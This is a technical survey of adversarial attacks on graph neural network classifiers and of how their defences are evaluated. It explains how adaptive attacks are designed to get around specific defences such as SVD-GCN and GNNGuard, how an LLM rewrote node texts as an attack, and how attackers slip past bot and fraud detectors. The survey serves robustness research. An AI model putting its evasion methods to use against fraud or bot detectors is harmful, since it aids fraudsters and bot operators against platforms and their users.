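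GNNGuard's low rank with word features seems to contradict Ngo and colleagues, who found it the best defence on Cora. Different scoring may partly explain the disagreement, since only a ranking by accuracy counts the nodes that a model gets wrong before the attack. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, GNNGuard with word features was 82.3% accurate on the clean Cora graph, nearly 4 points below a GCN, and on Computer it was 12 points below. The attacks also differ. One study changed at most five links for each target, and the other changed links equal to 20% of the total in the graph.

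Changing the text instead of the links reverses the ranking again. In this attack, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes. GNNGuard and RUNG, which did well against changed links, did badly, while a plain GCN and GAT held up. A filter that compares texts will cut a node off from its real neighbours once its text is false, whereas in a GCN the neighbours' texts can outweigh the false one. The GraphLLMs also lost accuracy. For one that reads a node's text together with its neighbours' texts, accuracy on Citeseer fell from 76.2% to 71.5% after the attack on links and to 43.8% after the attack on text.

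Lei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness to changed text and robustness to changed links. They propose SFT-auto, a language model that first judges whether a node's text or its links look tampered with, then relies on the other. Its robustness was more balanced than that of the other models, but its training examples included nodes with text taken from another class, which resembles the attack in the test.

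The text attack may also make the original label wrong, because the instructions to GPT-4o-mini require a text that does not belong to the original class. If a paper on databases now has an abstract about robotics, a model that predicts "robotics" has classified the new text correctly, but the benchmark counts an error because the label is still "databases". The GCN keeps its original prediction and is counted as correct, so the ranking partly favors models that ignore the text.

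## Designing an attack against a particular defence

Researchers usually compute an attack on an undefended GCN and apply the result to every defence they test. A defence can then look strong just because it blocks changes that the attacker had no reason to avoid. The first toy node has a total of +1, and two added links to −1 nodes flip it. Suppose a defence deletes every link between nodes with few features in common. An attacker who does not know this rule may pick two −1 nodes that share no features with the target. The defence deletes both links, the total stays at +1, and the attack fails. An attacker who knows the rule picks two −1 nodes that pass the filter, and flips the node with the same number of added links.

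Researchers who study image classifiers had learned some years earlier to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence. As Mujkanovic and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of nine defences that had seemed to work because they spoiled the gradients an attacker relies on. Almost nobody who proposed a defence for graphs had tested it with an adaptive attack. Many had studied the links added by a single attack, usually Nettack, found a property that distinguished them, and built a filter for it.

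### Six steps, and how they work on SVD-GCN

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend six steps: work out how the defence operates, probe it for obvious weaknesses, attack it with gradients, fix the gradients if the defence makes them unreliable, choose a loss that reflects whether the attack succeeds, and tune the attack's settings. They use SVD-GCN as an example.

SVD-GCN rebuilds the adjacency matrix from only its largest components, so the attacker has to find changes that survive the rebuilding.

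Probing for weaknesses starts with simple attacks, such as reusing changes that worked on a related model. For attacks on a single node, another option is greedy brute force, which tries every possible change to a link at the target or at one of its neighbours, runs the defended model each time, keeps the most damaging change and repeats. It needs no gradients and little insight into the defence, yet it was often the strongest local attack in the study. Nettack does badly against SVD-GCN because it uses its budget on links that mostly disappear when the defence rebuilds the adjacency matrix.

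For the gradient attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest starting with FGA, which quickly shows whether an idea works because it needs only one gradient calculation, and then moving to PGD. For poisoning, they recommend differentiating through training, as Metattack does. Their own version, Meta-PGD, combines this with PGD. It adjusts the probabilities of many changes together and can revise early ones, whereas Metattack makes one final link change at a time.

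On SVD-GCN, the gradients are useless at first, because a tiny change to the graph can alter the components a great deal. The solution is to replace the unstable calculation with a simpler one during the search. If $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes and LRA stands for the low-rank approximation that the defence computes, the attack uses

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W,$$

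where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The first term does not depend on the attack. In the second, $W_{uv}$ estimates how much of a change to the link between $u$ and $v$ will survive.

$W_{uv}$ is the average of two scores, one for each node. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and across the graph they sum to the number of components the defence keeps. If it keeps 50 components of a graph with 2,485 nodes, the average score is about 0.02. A new link between two average nodes retains about 2% of its strength, while a link between two nodes that score 0.8 retains 80%. Nettack treats both links as if they had full strength. The adaptive attack is more likely to add the stronger link, and in practice it mostly connects nodes that already have many links.

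The attacker uses this approximation only to search for changes to the graph. The final test runs the altered graph through the complete defence, so a poor approximation can weaken the attack but cannot make a failed attack look successful.

The next step is to choose the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a higher loss does not always mean a better attack. Suppose one change leaves the target with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.35 and 0.25 for two others. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is still correct. Another change gives 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 and 0.05 for the others. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the prediction is now wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and fails. The margin between the correct class and its closest rival is 0.05 after the first change and −0.05 after the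 second, so an attack that minimises the margin picks the second and succeeds. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues often use a version of the margin that levels off, so that the attack gains little by pushing an already misclassified node further.

Tuning an attack can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Metattack was among the best poisoning attacks when it simulated the victim's training with plain gradient descent, but with the Adam optimiser it did worse than reusing the changes from an evasion attack.

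### Adapting the attack to seven defences

The table shows the main obstacle that each of the seven defences in the study presents, and how Mujkanovic and colleagues dealt with it.

| Defence | Obstacle for the attacker | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between papers with few shared words | Search only among links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Discards changes in small components, and has unstable gradients | Weight each change by how much of it survives |
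| RobustGCN | Nothing that blocks gradients | Run an ordinary gradient attack on the defended model |
| ProGNN | Learns its own cleaned graph, with results that depend on the random seed | Attack several copies trained with different seeds |
| GNNGuard | A hard similarity threshold hides the gradients of filtered links | Let the gradients through during the search |
| GRAND | Random erasing makes the gradients noisy | Fix the randomness, and start from an attack on ProGNN |
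| Soft-Median | Compares a node only with its existing neighbours | Compare it with every node, so that possible new links have gradients too |

Several of these obstacles only make the search harder. If GNNGuard's threshold cuts off the calculation and leaves a link with a gradient of zero, the attacker loses a signal, but the model may still be vulnerable. An evaluation that runs PGD on such a defence without repairing the gradients can be weak even though it is nominally adaptive.

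SVD-GCN's developers had already tried an attack that took account of the defence. It produced fractional links, which no real graph contains, and even with that extra freedom it did less damage than the later attack. A first working version of the later attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the attack on Jaccard-GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it first. Three days is a small part of a research project, although the attack on ProGNN needed much more trial and error.

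### A score that covers every budget

Two defences can change places when the budget changes, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise the whole range of budgets in one number. At each budget $b$ they take the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved, which gives a falling curve $c(b)$. They compare it with $a_{\text{MLP}}$, the accuracy of a features-only network. The relative area under the curve is

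$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Past that point, a defender would do better to throw the links away.

Suppose a GNN is 20 percentage points more accurate than the features-only network on the unattacked graph, and this advantage falls linearly to zero when the attacker can change 10% of the links. The triangle under this line has area $\tfrac12\times0.20\times0.10=0.010$. If the advantage reaches zero only at 20% of the links, the area doubles to 0.020. The published scores use a different scale, on which 0% means no better than the features-only network and 100% means perfect accuracy throughout.

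The relative area corrects a fault of misclassification rates, which can make a model that ignores the graph look robust. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link and had a misclassification rate of zero. A model that classifies from features alone has a relative area of about zero, which more fairly reflects what it gains from the graph. For local attacks, however, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the ordinary area, without subtracting the features-only accuracy, because their attacks eventually flip almost every target. A model that ignores links can still score well on the ordinary area.

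A single number also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A defence whose advantage starts at 10 points and falls steadily to zero at a 20% budget has an area of 0.010, the same as the first example. If the attacker can change 2% of the links, the defence in the first example has an advantage of 16 points and this one has 9. At 10%, the first has no advantage and this one has 5 points. An operator who knows roughly how many links an attacker can change needs the curve as well as the score.

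### How much robustness the defences kept

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and sorted them by how they work. They chose seven to test, usually the most cited of each kind, before running any experiments, so they did not pick defences because they turned out to be easy to break. They used five random splits each of Cora-ML and Citeseer. The attacker could change only links but knew everything about the model and the data.

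They compared the adaptive attacks with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. For global attacks, they transferred the strongest of several at each budget, so their baseline is stronger than the usual one. They also tuned each defence and the undefended GCN to do as well as possible against the adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the unattacked graph.

With adaptive attacks, the area scores were 40% lower on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is relative to the old score, so in the example above, a score of 0.010 would fall to 0.006. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that published estimates of robustness are roughly 40% too optimistic, although a 40% drop means the old score is two-thirds higher than the new one. SVD-GCN's near-total collapse under global attacks also raises the average drop.

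Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it was. GRAND and Soft-Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than earlier papers had reported, and GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage, although it had the lowest misclassification rates on citation graphs in the transfer tests by Ngo and colleagues.

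SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% and 9% in the two global settings, which were apparently poisoning with 2.5% of the links changed and evasion with 5% changed. The dataset has seven classes, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

Changes to nodes' correct classes, which a large budget can cause, cannot explain this collapse in accuracy. This version of Cora-ML has 5,069 links, so a 5% budget allows 253 changes, which touch at most 506 nodes. The test set has nearly 2,000 nodes, so at 9% accuracy SVD-GCN must have misclassified at least 1,300 test nodes whose own links had not changed. The local results are harder to interpret because the attacker there could change up to twice as many links as the target had.

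The comparison with the undefended GCN probably makes the defences look better than they are. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, so the GCN's measured robustness is likely to be close to its true robustness. Each defence has been tested against an adaptive attack from only one team, and a better attack could lower its score further.

The study does not cover adversarial training, which did well in the Graph Robustness Benchmark. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out partly because an adaptive poisoning attack would have to simulate a great many attacks in a single training run. Under poisoning, the defender also starts from a graph the attacker has already altered, so adversarial training may teach the model to retain the attacker's changes.

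Most of the defences cannot run on large graphs. In a small additional experiment, Mujkanovic and colleagues built Cosine-GCN, a version of Jaccard-GCN for features that are not simple word lists, and tested it on the 169,000 papers of OGB-arXiv. It showed some robustness to a transferred attack, but under an adaptive version of PR-BCD it did slightly worse than an undefended GCN. They used only one random seed.

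### Stored attacks as a minimum test

Designing a new attack for every new defence takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs that their strongest attacks produced. Researchers can run a new defence on these graphs, or train it on them to test for poisoning. If the defence loses its advantage on any of the graphs, they can conclude that it is not robust in the worst case without designing a new attack.

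The perturbed graphs are useful because attacks on one defence often work on others. Attacks built for ProGNN transferred particularly well. But in 15 of 16 comparisons of global attacks on Cora-ML, the most damaging attack was the one built for the model under test.

A defence that passes may therefore still be weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of SVD-GCN. If it were invented today and tested on the collection without the graphs made to attack it, it would partly pass, even though an attack designed for it defeats it.

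The collection also covers only changes to links in two citation graphs, so it cannot test a fraud detector that relies on other data. Because the graphs are public, researchers who try many versions of a defence and keep the one that does best on them may end up with one that suits those particular graphs.

Neither stored nor adaptive attacks can rescue a transductive test of evasion, which a model can pass by memorising the clean graph.

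### Attacks on graph transformers

Graph transformers are a newer type of model in which a node can draw on every other node, not just its neighbours. To take account of the links, most use positional encodings, which describe where a node sits in the graph, for example by its degree or its distance from other nodes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, published in a journal in September 2025, presents the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers, covering Graphormer, SAN, GRIT, GPS and Polynormer.

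The difficulty is again with gradients. PGD and PR-BCD treat a link as something that can be partly present, but the length of a shortest path is always a whole number of steps. The researchers therefore built a substitute for each model that accepts partial links. They required it to make the same predictions as the original on an ordinary graph, to change its output continuously as a link goes from absent to present, and to run without much more time or memory.

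Graphormer learns a separate vector for each degree. If partial links give a node a degree of 3.4, the substitute uses 60% of the vector for degree 3 plus 40% of the vector for degree 4. For distances, a link with probability $p$ counts as $1/p$ steps, so a link with a probability of 0.1 is ten steps long and rarely shortens a path. A certain link has length one and an absent link has infinite length, so distances are unchanged in a graph without partial links.

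The researchers attacked 50 test graphs from each of four datasets. Two datasets contain trees of retweets, which the models classify as spreading fake or genuine news. The attack adds real users from other trees and keeps the result a valid tree. Changing 2% of the links this way halved the accuracy of some models. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers on this task. But on CLUSTER, a dataset of artificial graphs, the transformers were more robust than the older models at small attack budgets.

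Adaptive attacks were not always the strongest. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, an attack transferred from a GCN damaged SAN more than the adaptive attack did. SAN's positional encodings come from a decomposition similar to the one in SVD-GCN, and the researchers suspect that their approximation of it made the gradients noisy. In some of the fake-news tests, the strongest attack was built for a different transformer. Evaluators should therefore also run transferred attacks and keep whichever result is worst for the model.

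The same study also tested adversarial training as a defence. The researchers trained Graphormer, one of the least robust of the five, on injection attacks generated as training progressed. On both fake-news datasets it became much more robust to injection and far outperformed a GCN trained in the same way. They attribute this to the transformer's ability to learn which nodes to attend to, whereas a GCN combines neighbours by a fixed rule. The result supports the earlier finding that adversarial training works better on flexible models.

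This is a good result for a defence from 2025, and a model cannot achieve it by memorising the test graphs, because they were not in the training data. But the same team designed both the attack and the defence, the training attacks were of the same kind as the test attacks, and one of the datasets has only 314 graphs. An independent team with a different attack could provide a much harder test.

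### Worst-case tests and practical tests

Mujkanovic and colleagues want adaptive attacks to become the standard test for every new defence, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the defence. They argue mainly that surviving a transferred attack shows only that a defence can suppress one narrow set of changes, so transferred attacks tend to overstate robustness. Kerckhoffs' principle, from security, is a separate reason to use adaptive attacks, since a defence that works only while its design is secret may fail once the design leaks.

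By contrast, Ngo and colleagues leave attacks designed to get around a defence's main mechanism out of their 2026 benchmark, because they want to test attacks and defences in a practical setting where neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They did run PR-BCD attacks computed both on a GCN surrogate and directly on the defended model, and describe the differences as marginal.

That comparison covers two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. The table shows the percentage of targets that RobustGCN misclassified under evasion.

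| Graph and attack | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, computed on a GCN | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.9 |
| Cora, computed on RobustGCN | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| Squirrel, computed on a GCN | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Squirrel, computed on RobustGCN | 37.7 | 46.4 | 46.3 | 47.7 |

On Cora, the attack that used the defended model did worse than the one that computed its changes on a GCN. Averaged over budgets and graphs, it also ranked lower against RobustGCN under both evasion and poisoning, on both homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Knowing the model cannot itself harm an attacker, who can still compute changes on a GCN, try both sets and keep the better one. With two changes on Cora, that attacker would achieve at least 58.0%. The direct search achieved 49.3%, so it missed better changes within its budget.

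The choice of defence probably explains much of the disagreement with Mujkanovic and colleagues. In the benchmark, RobustGCN was about as easy to attack on Cora as an undefended GCN, so an attacker gains almost nothing by learning how it works. SVD-GCN blocks most of an ordinary attack but has a weakness elsewhere that an attacker who knows the defence can exploit. Ngo and colleagues did not run this comparison on GNNGuard, where knowing the similarity filter should matter much more. They also did not redesign the attack for each defence, although most of the seven defences in the earlier study required some redesign.

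Both results can be right, because directing a standard attack at a defence makes little difference when the defence offers little protection, but designing an attack around a defence that depends on a filter can matter a lot. The 2026 comparison is weak evidence that adaptive attacks are unnecessary, because it leaves out the cases where they help most.

An adaptive test estimates the most damage any attacker could do within the budget, and so whether the defence's mechanism works. A transfer test estimates the damage from attackers who do not know which defence they face and use published attacks built for a GCN. A platform that expects such attackers may reasonably care about the transfer result, but low damage in that test does not show that the defence will hold once attackers adapt.

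The practical test is also less realistic than its name suggests, because its attacker still has the whole graph and the training labels, and can rewire links between accounts it does not control. The worst-case test has the same fault. The attack on SVD-GCN connects nodes that already have many links, but the operator of a social bot cannot make two celebrities follow each other. SVD-GCN might hold up better against that operator, but this would need to be tested. BOCLOAK changed only a bot's links and profile, and still got past a detector protected by GNNGuard.

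On a small graph, a researcher can easily use greedy brute force to design an attack that uses full knowledge of the defence but only feasible actions. The researcher lists the changes that a real attacker could make, runs the defended model on each and keeps the most damaging one. A bot in TwiBot-22 has more than a million permitted links, too many to try one by one, but PR-BCD can search them in random blocks if the researcher draws the blocks only from those links.

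## Testing on records of real attacks

Researchers decide what a simulated attacker tries, even when they carefully limit what it can do. Real attackers chose their actions for their own reasons and without access to the model now being tested, so researchers can use graphs of recorded attacks to test whether a detector copes with behaviour that no researcher designed. These graphs are less useful for explaining why a detector failed, because each one records a single course of events and somebody had to decide afterwards which nodes were hostile.

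### Who attacked, and who supplied the labels

The table lists three records of real adversaries, one of red teams, and BotSim-24, which falls between recorded and generated attacks.

| Dataset | Adversary | Source of the labels | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-22 | Unknown operators of Twitter bots | Experts for 1,000 accounts, then rules and detectors for the rest | Which bots belong to the same campaign |
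| YelpChi | People whose reviews Yelp filtered out | Yelp's own filter | Fake reviews that the filter missed |
| Elliptic | Scammers, ransomware operators and other criminals using Bitcoin | Investigators at Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency | Labels for 77% of transactions, and the names of the criminals |
| DARPA exercises | Red teams attacking monitored computers | The teams' own account of what they did | Criminal motives, and a normal population of users |
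| BotSim-24 | Bots run by language models | Known from the simulation | A real operator with something to lose |

For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million accounts by following links outward from the account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Five experts judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts. To label the rest, the researchers combined eight hand-written rules with seven classifiers trained on 800 of these accounts. Three of the classifiers were graph models: a GCN, a GAT and an R-GCN, the model on which BotRGCN is built. A final network, trained on the combined output, agreed with the experts on 90.5% of the 200 held-out accounts.

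If that rate applies to the whole dataset, about 95,000 labels are wrong, while only 139,943 accounts are labeled "bot". Some of the accounts labeled "bot" that detectors classify as human, including those that BOCLOAK copies, may therefore be human.

The labels may also favour detectors like the ones that produced them. Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors, and the three most accurate on TwiBot-22 were BotRGCN, GAT and GCN, the same three kinds of graph model that helped to label the data. On TwiBot-20, an older dataset labelled by crowdworkers, the GCN ranked thirteenth. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the labels are biased, but it is a reason not to rank detectors on TwiBot-22 alone.

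Dou and colleagues tested CARE-GNN on YelpChi, a graph of Yelp reviews. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) measured how closely each review's features in this graph match those of reviews of the same product in the same month. The average similarity was 0.306 for filtered reviews and 0.293 for the others. A defence that looks for nodes unlike their neighbours therefore has little difference to detect in this graph.

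Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released the Elliptic dataset in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. It is a graph of 203,769 transactions whose links show money passing from one transaction to the next. The data run from January 2016 to October 2017, according to Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*. A transaction counts as illicit if its sender belongs to an illicit category, and investigators identify senders partly by rules of thumb. One such rule is that criminals may avoid combining many addresses in one payment, because combining them helps analysts work out which addresses share an owner. Criminals do use this tactic to evade detection, but the rule also influences the labels, so a model can score well by learning the investigators' rule.

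DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its Transparent Computing exercises in the late 2010s. Red teams broke into computers that logged their processes, files and network connections, and researchers turned these logs into graphs. The red teams wrote down what they had done, so few attacks should be missing from the record. But researchers have to decide which nodes near an attack count as malicious, and a generous definition can make a detector look better. The exercises also covered only a few campaigns, and most of the background activity was scripted.

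The bot accounts in BotSim-24 are known, and no optimiser chose their links to fool a particular detector. However, researchers designed the simulation, and its bots have no money or reputation at stake. Mukherjee and colleagues report a substantial drop in existing detectors' performance on these bots. Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because BotSim-24 differs from the Twitter datasets in size, density and labelling as well as in its use of language models.

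### Splitting by time and by attacker

A random split can put one of an attacker's accounts in the training set and another in the test set, or train a model on March to detect fraud in February. A more realistic test chooses a cutoff date $T$ and uses

$$\text{train}=\{i:\ t_i\le T\},\qquad \text{test}=\{i:\ t_i>T,\ g_i\notin\mathcal{G}_{\text{train}}\},$$

where $t_i$ is the date of item $i$, $g_i$ is the person, group or campaign behind it, and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{train}}$ contains every group in the training data. The researcher should report results for each later period separately. Attackers who appear on both sides of the cutoff deserve a separate score, since recognising a returning attacker is useful but easier.

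Researchers also need to choose the model's settings using data from before the test period. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) divides Elliptic's 49 time steps, which are about two weeks apart, into steps 1–34 for training, 35–41 for validation and 42–49 for testing.

Even when a test is split by date, the features can leak later information. Elliptic++, an extension of Elliptic, describes each Bitcoin address by 55 features that summarise its whole history, including payments made after a detector would have had to judge it. Its standard split also ignores dates. Liang and colleagues recomputed the features from earlier payments only and split the addresses by when they first appeared. The F1 score of a random forest fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and the forest no longer beat simple logistic regression. Some of that drop may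 reflect real changes in crime over time, since the new split also makes the model predict a later period.

The original Elliptic data have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues cite an audit by Šafář and others, which found that most of the features meant to describe a single transaction instead summarise its addresses, using data that include the test period.

*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers don't hold out groups. The experiments use Elliptic2, a dataset of small networks of wallets through which money passes from a sender to a legitimate service. A network counts as suspicious if its sender is illicit. Uddin scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores roughly the share of suspicious cases, here 2–3%.

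On a random split, a model with 456 features scored 0.975. A lookup table that only recorded how often each sender had been suspicious in the training data scored 0.954, so the model hardly needed to learn how laundering works. When Uddin held out senders, the model's score fell to 0.746. A version of the model without information about senders fell from 0.619 to 0.186.

Holding out groups can introduce a new shortcut. A few large, mostly legitimate services are connected to so many of the networks that Uddin had to leave them on both sides of the split. Unfamiliar senders were therefore more likely to be suspicious, and a model could score better just by flagging them. Uddin checked for this with a baseline that scores each network only by its share of unfamiliar senders.

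On Elliptic++ transactions, holding out sending addresses lowered the score much less, from 0.986 to 0.883. Uddin grouped transactions that shared any sending address, directly or through a chain of other transactions. Uddin concludes that recognising senders is a negligible shortcut in this dataset, because people often use a Bitcoin address only a few times. But a criminal who uses separate addresses for each payment would still appear in both training and test data, so this result does not show that the model can detect new criminals.

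TwiBot-22 does not identify campaigns, so Feng and colleagues used communities as a substitute. They trained detectors on one of ten communities and tested them on another. This separates campaigns only roughly, because accounts from the same community can have different operators and one operator can work in several communities. On the random split of the whole dataset, GAT was 3.8 points more accurate than LOBO, a detector that uses profiles and text, but it was 2.55 points less accurate on average across the community tests.

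### What happened when a dark market closed

Uddin notes that Weber and colleagues found all their models did badly on Elliptic after a dark market, an online marketplace for illegal goods, shut down late in the period the data cover. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) gives results for individual time steps. The table shows them for GraphSAGE, a GNN, trained here on steps 1–34. Recall is the share of illicit transactions that the model found.

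| Time step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 0.360 | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 0.040 | 0.027 |

The average F1 fell from 0.381 for steps 35–42 to 0.028 for steps 43–49. Maganti argues that illicit transactions still looked much the same but became much rarer, so a decision threshold suited to the training data no longer worked.

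The numbers do not support that explanation. Recall is the share of illicit transactions that the model finds, so it does not change when illicit transactions become rarer, as long as they look the same as before and the threshold stays fixed. By step 49 the illicit share was back above its level at step 42, yet the model found only 4% of illicit transactions. Only 2% of the transactions it flagged were illicit, so flagging transactions at random would have worked better.

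A different threshold would not have helped much either. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks transactions without fixing a threshold, fell from 0.483 before step 43 to 0.031 afterwards. A random ranking would score about 0.033, the average share of illicit transactions in the later period.

Maganti also reports that the overall distribution of features remained fairly stable. But most labelled transactions are legitimate, so the illicit ones could change a lot without much effect on the overall distribution. The most likely explanation is that the illicit transactions after step 42 differed from those in the training data.

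This could have happened without any criminal changing tactics. If many of the transactions that the model detected came from the closed market, the remaining ones would have come from other criminals, who may always have behaved differently. Or the market's former users may have moved elsewhere or tried harder to hide from the police. Elliptic does not name the entities behind its transactions, so researchers cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. If they had the names, they could follow the criminals who were active both before and after the closure. The model would still detect these criminals' transactions if only the mix of criminals had changed, but would miss them if their behaviour had changed.

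Even a change in behaviour would not show that criminals were adapting to this detector, because the data end in 2017 and Weber and colleagues published the first models trained on them in 2019. Performance had also fallen by more than half between steps 35 and 42, before the closure. The example is therefore good evidence that detectors can fail as crime changes, but it does not show how well they resist attack.

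The exact values need some caution because the labelled transactions that Maganti lists by time step add up to 14,650, while the paper gives a total of 16,670 for the same period. Elsewhere, the paper reports an F1 of 0.689 for GraphSAGE over the whole test period, which suggests that the results by time step come from a weaker model. Still, the paper describes the same collapse for every model, including a random forest that uses no learned graph structure. The random forest's F1 of 0.821 over the whole period would have hidden the collapse if it were the only score reported.

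### How the labels and the history mislead

Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 accounts are bots. The platform's old detector caught 60 of them and flagged no humans, so the record labels those 60 accounts as bots and the other 940 as human. An exact copy of the old detector would get a perfect score on this record. A new detector that flagged all 100 bots and no humans would be scored as having 40 false positives and a precision of only 60%.

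The 40 bots missing from the record are the ones that evaded detection, so they matter most to a robustness test. YelpChi has this problem because its labels come from Yelp's filter. Tests on Elliptic leave out unlabelled transactions, which avoids treating undetected criminals as legitimate. But these tests cover only the 23% of transactions that investigators could attribute, which may be easier to classify than the rest.

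Researchers can reduce the problem by asking human reviewers to check a random sample of the accounts that the old and new detectors label differently. In the example, checking 20 of the 40 disputed accounts would probably be enough to show that the new detector is right. The reviewers should not see either detector's labels. Even expert reviewers will miss some well-disguised bots.

Even if the labels were correct, the attackers faced a different defence. A fraudster on Yelp had reason to evade Yelp's filter, but not a GNN built years later. A recorded attack therefore resembles a transfer attack. A new defence that checks something earlier attackers had no reason to disguise may work very well on the recorded attacks but stop working soon after a platform adopts it.

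Records of past attacks cannot show how the attackers would have responded to the new defence. Splitting the records by time does not solve this, because the later attackers were responding to whatever the platform used then. Seeing their response would require a new red-team exercise with the defence in place, or a platform that introduces it for some users and watches what attackers do next. Without such a test, an adaptive attack limited to feasible actions is the closest substitute.

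### Whether gains on generated attacks carry over

Bayram and Cordy directly compare generated and recorded adversaries. They train their detector, CB-RBM, only on accounts assumed to be legitimate. It learns how an account's features normally relate to the average features of its neighbours, and flags accounts whose features get little support from their neighbours. They tested it on a graph of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, 0.7% of which had been used for phishing, and on a graph of about 11,000 Reddit users, 3.3% of whom Reddit had banned.

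The generated attacks inject new nodes in four ways. Two give the new node a random neighbourhood and either suspicious or legitimate-looking features. A third links it to a group of 50 decoys, and the last links it to the ten legitimate nodes with the most links. CB-RBM's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random adversary as more suspicious than a random legitimate node, was about 0.97 or higher against all four attacks on both graphs. When it scored the recorded adversaries in their own neighbourhoods, its AUROC was 0.84 for the phishing wallets and 0.54 for the banned Reddit users, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

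The reason seems to be that the detector checks whether a node's neighbourhood fits the node, and in two of the generated attacks it does not. Real adversaries have had time to build a neighbourhood that fits. On Reddit, the average similarity between users and their neighbours was 0.71 for banned users and 0.68 for legitimate ones, so the banned users fitted in at least as well.

Testing on recorded attacks also seems to change which detector looks best. The next table shows the percentage of phishing wallets that each detector found when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of legitimate wallets. GraphSAGE and GAT had 932 labelled phishing wallets to learn from, while CB-RBM had none.

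| Detector | Generated nodes with random neighbourhoods | Recorded wallets with their own neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| CB-RBM | 100 | 66 |
| GraphSAGE | 90 | 81 |
| GAT | 75 | 84–89 |

The last column combines separate experiments, and the GNNs' figures cover several periods, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In a different comparison by Bayram and Cordy, CB-RBM finds 100% of phishing nodes over time and GAT finds 84–89%. But CB-RBM's 100% is for injected nodes, which are not realistic attacks because they combine the features of real phishing wallets with artificial neighbourhoods. GAT had to classify the wallets in the original graph.

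CB-RBM performed even worse when an optimiser with full access to it adjusted the features and neighbourhood data of recorded adversaries. At the largest budget, its AUROC was 0.66 on Ethereum and 0.07 on Reddit, where it almost always ranked the adversary as less suspicious than a legitimate user. These scores are a worst case, because the optimiser could change the neighbourhood data freely, which no real account holder can do. They still show that results on the original records are a poor guide to how a detector will perform against an attacker who knows it.

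Most of CB-RBM's advantage on generated attacks did not carry over to recorded ones. This result covers one detector on two graphs, and CB-RBM detects injected nodes, whereas GNNGuard, RUNG and adversarial training are meant to keep a classifier's predictions correct when the graph changes. Bayram and Cordy did not test those defences, and it still seems to be unknown whether the defences' gains carry over to recorded fraud, bots or intrusions. A researcher could start by training the same GNN with and without each defence on the early part of a record, then comparing how many new attackers each version finds in every later period at the same false-alarm rate.
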